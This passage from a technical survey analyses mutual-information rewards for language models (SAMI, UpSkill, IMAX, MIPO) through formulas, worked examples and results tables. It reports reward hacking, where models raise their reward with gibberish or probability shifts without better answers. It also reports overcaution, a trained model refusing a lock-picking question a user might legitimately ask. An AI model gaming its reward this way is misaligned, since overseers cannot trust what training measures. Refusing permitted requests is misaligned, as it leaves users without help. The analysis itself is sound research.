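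The dialogue experiments with trained metrics and backward rewards include no comparable curve of human ratings during training. Deriu and colleagues recorded the reward after each pass through the data, and the *DialoGPT* team saw the reward rise on validation data, but neither record shows when the replies began to get worse. To stop training before that point, developers would need to check the replies at intervals, using human raters or a measure that the model is not trained on.

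## Mutual-information training of large language models

Reinforcement learning can leave a language model giving nearly the same answer at every attempt. In *UpSkill*, Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small transformer for solving arithmetic puzzles. Before this training, it solved 31.3% of them in one attempt and 66.5% within five. Afterwards, both figures were 79.3%, so the four extra attempts no longer helped. The entropy of its outputs fell from 0.723 to 0.013.

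Shah and colleagues explain the collapse with the example of a model that gives "Yes" a 70% chance of being right and "No" 30%. Likelihood training would preserve that split, but a reward for correct answers pushes the model towards answering "Yes" every time. Beam search had a similar effect on the dialogue models of 2015, but only when they generated replies, whereas training with this reward removes the alternatives from the model itself.

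Answers can also be too similar across users. *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance* (Nam, Li and Jaques, 2026) cites 2025 research by Jiang and colleagues on the homogeneity of language models, which may lead the models to ignore a user's circumstances.

Both teams turned to mutual information, but they tied the reply to something other than the message. Let c be a written principle, a user's preferences or the number of a strategy. The score becomes

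log p(T|S, c) − log p(T|S)

and its average is the conditional mutual information between replies and c, given the message. The message S now appears in both terms, so a reply earns nothing by revealing it. A copy of the message is about equally likely whatever c is, and scores about zero. Variety also counts in a way that it did not in AIM, because a high average requires different replies to the same message when c changes.

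### SAMI: replies that fit written principles

In *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels*, Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) used this idea to teach base models, which have only learned to predict text, to follow instructions about behaviour. Their method, SAMI, needs no human preference labels or example replies.

First, a language model writes principles, such as "be concise", together with their opposites. Picking one version of each principle gives a "constitution". For each message, the program draws two constitutions and the model writes a reply under each. The program then computes the probability of each reply under both constitutions, and training makes each reply more probable under its own constitution than under the other. For one reply, the estimate is

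log [ p(T|S, own constitution) / average of p(T|S, c) over the sampled constitutions ]

The average of this quantity is a lower bound on the conditional mutual information. Unlike the variational bound in AIM, it needs no backward model, because the language model computes every probability. With K constitutions, the bound cannot exceed log K, because the average in the denominator is at least 1/K of the numerator. For two constitutions, the limit is log 2, or about 0.69.

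The second half of SAMI's loss fixes the constitution and compares the two replies. The derivation divides each reply's probability by its general probability, p(T|S), then drops that division by assuming that all sampled replies have the same general probability. This assumption is poor when the replies differ in length, as some invented log-probabilities show.

| | Under "be concise" | Under "be thorough" |
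|---|---|---|
| Short reply, written under "be concise" | −20 | −21 |
| Long reply, written under "be thorough" | −62 | −60 |

Each reply is more probable under its own constitution, so the first half of the loss works as intended. For "be thorough", however, the second half compares −60 with −21 and gives the long reply a share of about one in 10¹⁷. With the division left in, its share would be 77%. The 2015 score included the missing term to stop likelihood from favouring replies that are common anyway. As published, the formula would strongly push the model to make the long reply more probable, which might contribute to the length bias that Fränken and colleagues report.

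SAMI trains a model on its own replies without using reinforcement learning. The program treats the replies as fixed training data and calculates the loss directly from their probabilities, with no reward or policy gradient. In each of three rounds, the latest model writes new replies and the program trains a fresh copy of the base model on them. For the smaller models, the rounds had only two, four and six updates of 128 examples each.

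### What SAMI achieved

GPT-4 judged pairs of replies to 250 test messages for each task, choosing the one that better fitted the constitution. For dialogue, Fränken and colleagues calculated one win rate for messages where SAMI's reply was longer than the base model's and another for the rest, then averaged the two so that length alone could not determine the result. They also compared both models with the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B.

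| Task | Model | Wins against its own base model | Wins against tuned Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | Mistral-7B | 66% | 54% |
| Harmless dialogue | Mistral-7B | 77% | 57% |
| Summaries | Mistral-7B | 71% | 47% |
| Summaries | Mixtral-8x7B | 63% | 65% |

The gains over the base models are clear. Fränken and colleagues also conclude from the dialogue results that SAMI aligns models better than instruction tuning does, which goes too far. With 250 messages, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so 54% could be chance and 57% is only just outside the range that chance would explain. Mixtral's 65% looks stronger, but Mixtral is a larger model and already won slightly more than half of these comparisons before SAMI training. The judge's question was also close to the training objective, as in the human test of 2015.

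The weaker model, tuned Mistral-7B, wrote the principles for the summaries in the table. Replacing it with Claude Opus changed the win rates by at most 3 points, so the method doesn't seem to need a strong model to write the principles. Fränken and colleagues also trained Llama 3 70B on 15 varied summary principles, including "talk like a pirate", and held back five others for testing. The trained model beat its base model 60% of the time on the learned principles and 63% on the new ones. This is good evidence that it had learned to follow principles in general rather than a few particular styles.

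In one example, the base model was asked how to pick a lock and listed tools and steps. Instead of answering, the SAMI model warned that lock-picking is illegal in most places and recommended a locksmith. A refusal is strong evidence that the constitution included a harmlessness principle, so the score would favour refusing even when the user had a legitimate reason to ask, such as being locked out of their own shed.

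Training with SAMI for too long produces "gibberish", which Fränken and colleagues prevented by keeping the early rounds short. A KL penalty did not help in their initial tests. SAMI also has a length bias, although its summaries became shorter when the principles included concision.

### UpSkill: one message, several strategies

In UpSkill, Shah and colleagues put a label, such as "Strategy 3", in front of each question and used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answers that depend on the label. The labels have no meaning at first. After training, the model answers each question once with each of five labels, and succeeds if at least one answer is right. This suits problems where a computer can check the answers, such as code with tests.

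For label z, the information reward is the sum over the words of the answer of

log p(word | S, z, earlier words) − log p(word | S, earlier words)

The total reward is the weighted mutual-information reward plus a reward for correctness, optionally minus a KL penalty. Training uses GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to each question and uses their average reward as the baseline.

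Shah and colleagues also prove that, under two assumptions, more mutual information makes at least one of several attempts more likely to succeed. For example, if two attempts each have a 50% chance of success, both fail 25% of the time. If one has a 90% chance and the other 10%, the average is the same but both fail only 9% of the time. The first assumption is that the answers under all labels together have the same distribution as the original model's answers. The second is that answers which differ more between labels also differ more in their chance of being right. The second assumption can fail if a model solves a problem the same way in English under one label and in Spanish under another, since almost every word changes but the chance of success may not.

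### The average over labels

The second term of the reward should be the word's probability when the label is unknown. Shah and colleagues compute it by averaging over all the labels with equal weights at every word, which is correct only for the first word. After that, the text so far is evidence about the label, so the average should weight each label by how probable it makes that text.

Suppose there are two labels. Under label 1, each of the first two words has probability 0.9, and under label 2, each has probability 0.1. The model is using label 1.

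| | First word | Second word | Both words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| True probability without the label | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Score with equal weights | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1.18 |
| True score | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

The true score cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, because there is only one label to identify. With equal weights, the score counts the same clue again at every word, so it would reach 5.9 after ten such words.

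The published formula therefore overestimates mutual information on average. The true probability is the best possible prediction of the next word without knowing the label, and subtracting the logarithm of a worse prediction leaves a larger number. The formula is thus an upper bound, and raising it does not guarantee that mutual information rises. AIM and SAMI raise lower bounds instead.

The error also favours differences that recur at every word over a single difference in method. This is consistent with some of what the models learned, but doesn't prove that the error caused it. One Qwen model used Spanish for one label, Chinese for another and programming syntax for a third. In two answers about laundry that Shah and colleagues print in full, different labels lead to the same calculations in different layouts. They also observed that word-level differences tend to reflect formatting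 or paraphrase. A second reward, based on the meaning of whole answers, often made training unstable.

### UpSkill's results

In the arithmetic puzzles, the information reward raised success within five attempts from 79.3% to 89.7%, but lowered success with one attempt from 79.3% to 39.0%. The model specialised in different operations under different labels, and some of these operations were risky. In a further experiment from the same starting accuracy, a model with a small KL penalty and no information reward did better, solving 90.8% of puzzles with one attempt and 94.0% within five. Adding the information reward to that set-up lowered both figures.

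The main test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with 2,000 problems for training and 500 for testing. The table gives the run with the highest five-attempt score for each kind of training.

| Model | Training | One attempt | Five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 53.4% | 86.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correctness | 58.5% | 89.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correctness and information | 64.7% | 93.0% |
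| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 77.0% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Correctness | 84.2% | 93.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Correctness and information | 78.0% | 94.0% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | None | 31.2% | 70.4% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | Correctness | 36.2% | 75.6% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | Correctness and information | 20.4% | 60.6% |

Qwen 2.5 improved on both measures. Llama gained 0.8 points over the best correctness-only run, or four problems out of 500, but its single attempts were 6.2 points worse. Shah and colleagues report a mean gain of about 3% for both models, but Llama's mean includes a correctness-only run that ended below the untrained model. The smallest model got worse on both measures.

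These figures also exclude failed runs. Shah and colleagues evaluated only runs in which both rewards rose during training, which happened in five of the twelve runs with the information reward. In a common failure, the model produced a different kind of "gibberish" for each label, which identified the label perfectly without solving anything. The smallest model often repeated one word or phrase endlessly.

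When the information reward was the only reward, Qwen's success rate within five attempts still rose from 86.0% to 91.2%, and Llama's from 90.4% to 91.2%. This training did not use correct answers, but the team had to use a checkpoint of each model from before its training collapsed. A KL penalty kept the smallest model from collapsing, and its five-attempt score ended 0.8 points above where it started. Here too, the reward was useful mainly while something else kept the model close to sensible text.

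### The backward form in prefix tuning

Xu, Chen and Chen (2026), in *How You Begin is How You Reason*, pursued the same goal with the backward form. Their method, IMAX, leaves the language model unchanged and trains only "soft prefixes", short series of vectors that go in front of the question and steer the answer. A classifier reads the question and the answer and guesses which prefix the model used. The reward is

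correctness + 0.01 × log q(z | S, T)

where q is the classifier's probability for the actual prefix. This is the variational bound of AIM with a prefix in place of the message. The classifier's task is much easier than that of AIM's backward model, because in the main experiments it only chooses between two prefixes.

Xu and colleagues reject the forward form for two reasons. First, it needs the probability of the answer averaged over all prefixes, and approximating that average by running the model once with no prefix biases the score, which then measures only how much a prefix changes the answer. If every prefix made the model answer in Spanish, each answer would be far more likely with its prefix than without one, so the score would be high even though the prefixes were indistinguishable. Second, a proper average requires computation for several prefixes per question.

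UpSkill avoids the shortcut by computing all five labels, which is practical for so few, but it wrongly gives them equal weight, which makes its estimate too high. IMAX's estimate is too low when its classifier is poor. The backward reward is also capped, because the classifier can assign a probability of at most 1, so a longer answer cannot be rewarded again for the same clue.

The table shows results for Qwen3 4B when the team trained the prefixes with GRPO, first on correctness alone and then on both correctness and the information reward.

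| Benchmark | Solved within four attempts | Average over single attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.48% to 94.47% | 71.97% to 76.14% |
| MATH-500 | 57.60% to 69.20% | 43.45% to 50.45% |
| Minerva Math | 21.69% to 23.90% | 13.33% to 11.86% |
| AMC | 70.64% to 71.06% | 39.64% to 38.07% |

The gain on MATH-500 is large compared with its standard error of about 2 points, but most of the other gains within four attempts are too small to distinguish from chance. With DAPO, another reinforcement-learning method, the MATH-500 score rose by 9.2 points and the AMC score fell by 4.1.

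A comparison on the smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B raises doubts about the cause of the gains. IMAX solved 60.0% of MATH-500 within four attempts with two prefixes and 58.6% with a single prefix per question, against 49.4% for training on correctness alone. With a single prefix, the classifier has only one possible answer and the information reward is constant, so identifying the prefix can't explain that gain over correctness-only training. Some of the difference between methods may come from how well a particular training run went.

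### Rewarding replies that fit the user

Nam and colleagues applied mutual information to personalisation. For example, a user with a doctorate in mathematics and a user in seventh grade need different answers to "Explain random variables". Their method, MIPO, has the starting model write one reply with the user's context and another with no context or with someone else's. MIPO then labels the first reply as preferred, without using a person or judge.

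The model learns from these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one without sampling new replies or computing a reward for them. So MIPO, like SAMI, is not reinforcement learning in the sense of the earlier dialogue experiments. It does have an implied reward, however. The best possible score for telling a reply written with the context from one written without it is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

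log p(T|S, c) − log p(T|S)

In DPO, the implied reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability and the starting model's, apart from a constant. Writing q for the trained model and setting the two equal gives

β log [ q(T|S, c) / p(T|S, c) ] = log p(T|S, c) − log p(T|S) + a constant

Solving for q and dividing by 1 + 1/β shows that the ideal trained model ranks replies by

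log p(T|S, c) − λ log p(T|S), where λ = 1/(1 + β)

This is the first form of the 2015 score, except that it adds the user's context to the message and compares the result with the ordinary reply to that message instead of with conversation in general. (This link is my inference from the two formulas.) *Context Steering* (2024), by He, Pandey, Schrum and Dragan, uses the same difference without training. The method runs the model with and without the context and scales the difference up or down as the model writes, so that a developer can choose how personal the reply should be.

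Nam and colleagues also tried the forward score as a reward for PPO, a policy-gradient method. In that version, the model being trained supplies both probabilities. The table averages results over three test sets. Each figure is the percentage of comparisons in which a language model judged the reply at least as good as a reference reply.

| Model | Context in the prompt, no training | Forward score as a reward | MIPO |
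|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 76.6 | 78.6 | 89.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.4 | 78.6 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47.3 | 36.3 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 62.9 | 63.3 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.0 | 68.6 | 71.4 |

The forward reward did worse than just including the context in 7 of the 15 combinations of model and test set, while MIPO did better in all 15. Nam and colleagues attribute the difference to reward hacking. MIPO's reward depends on the fixed starting model, but when the reward depends on the model being trained, that model can raise it by changing its probabilities without improving its replies. The bias that Xu and colleagues describe is another possible cause, since the forward reward uses a single run without the context as a shortcut. A model could score well by writing in the same odd way whenever any context is present.

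The table's comparison is imperfect because MIPO's figures are the best results from several ways of choosing the rejected reply, and because PPO and DPO differ in more than the source of the reward. On one test set, two results for the PPO-trained Llama 3B and Qwen 3B are identical to the second decimal, including their standard deviations, which suggests a copying error. On the largest model in the table, combining rewards again worked better than using the information reward alone. The best method there was PPO with the forward score and a language-model judge's rating combined, which averaged 76.3.

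MIPO also made replies less alike. Nam and colleagues measured this with self-BLEU, the overlap among a model's own outputs. Self-BLEU fell for all five models, from 0.310 to 0.256 for Qwen 1.5B but only from 0.310 to 0.309 for Qwen 7B. Ordinary likelihood training on the preferred replies raised it slightly. The variety comes from giving different users different answers, so a user who repeats a question will not necessarily get a new answer.

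A version without user context pairs the preferred reply, written for the actual message, with a reply to a random other message. It raised Llama 1B's average score on mathematics and multiple-choice questions from 37.7% to 45.3%, but Qwen 7B's only from 91.7% to 92.2%. This version trains for mutual information between message and reply, which led DialoGPT to parrot messages, but Nam and colleagues do not report copying. One likely reason is that every preferred reply comes from the starting model, which rarely copies the question as its answer.

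### Personal details that nobody needs

Personalisation gives assistants a new way to repeat what the user already knows. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how quickly commercial systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, have adopted memory that persists across sessions. These systems store many facts about a user, most of which are irrelevant to any given question.

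Suppose an assistant has stored the fact that a user keeps bees, and the user asks how long to boil spaghetti.

| | "About nine minutes." | "About nine minutes, time enough to check your hives." |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the stored fact | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Probability without it | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| Mutual-information score | 0 | 6.9 |
| Relative weight after ideal training, β = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

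The starting model is 500 times more likely to give the plain reply than the remark about hives. The remark is 1,000 times more likely when the model has the stored fact than when it doesn't, so ideal training at β = 1 multiplies the remark's weight by 1,000 and makes it twice as likely as the plain reply. The plain reply remains more likely only if β is above about 1.1.

The formula suggests that this resembles parroting. In both cases, the reply scores well by returning something the user supplied, whether or not the user wanted it back. The personal version may be harder to notice because, unlike a parroted reply, the reply about hives answers the question. It also adds a remark that some people might enjoy the first time.

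The tests of MIPO would not reveal such a fault, because their contexts are preferences about how to answer, and using those is nearly always right. For two of the three test sets, GPT-4o inferred the preferences from replies that the same users had chosen and rejected. The judges rated how well each reply addressed the context, so a needless mention would count in the reply's favour. A better test would include questions for which the stored facts are irrelevant and count how often the replies mention them.

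Mutual information can also help keep irrelevant facts out of the prompt. *Response-Aware User Memory Selection for LLM Personalization* (Fisher, Neville and Park, 2026) uses it to choose which stored facts to include, favouring those that make the model's response less uncertain. Most systems instead pick facts that resemble the question. In the spaghetti example, the fact about bees barely changes the starting model's replies, since the remark about hives has a probability of only 0.001 and adds about 0.007 to the average score. A selector using this score would probably leave the fact out, whereas training on the score would make the remark about hives more likely. Selection works less well when the model already tends to mention whatever is in its prompt, because every stored fact would then look informative.
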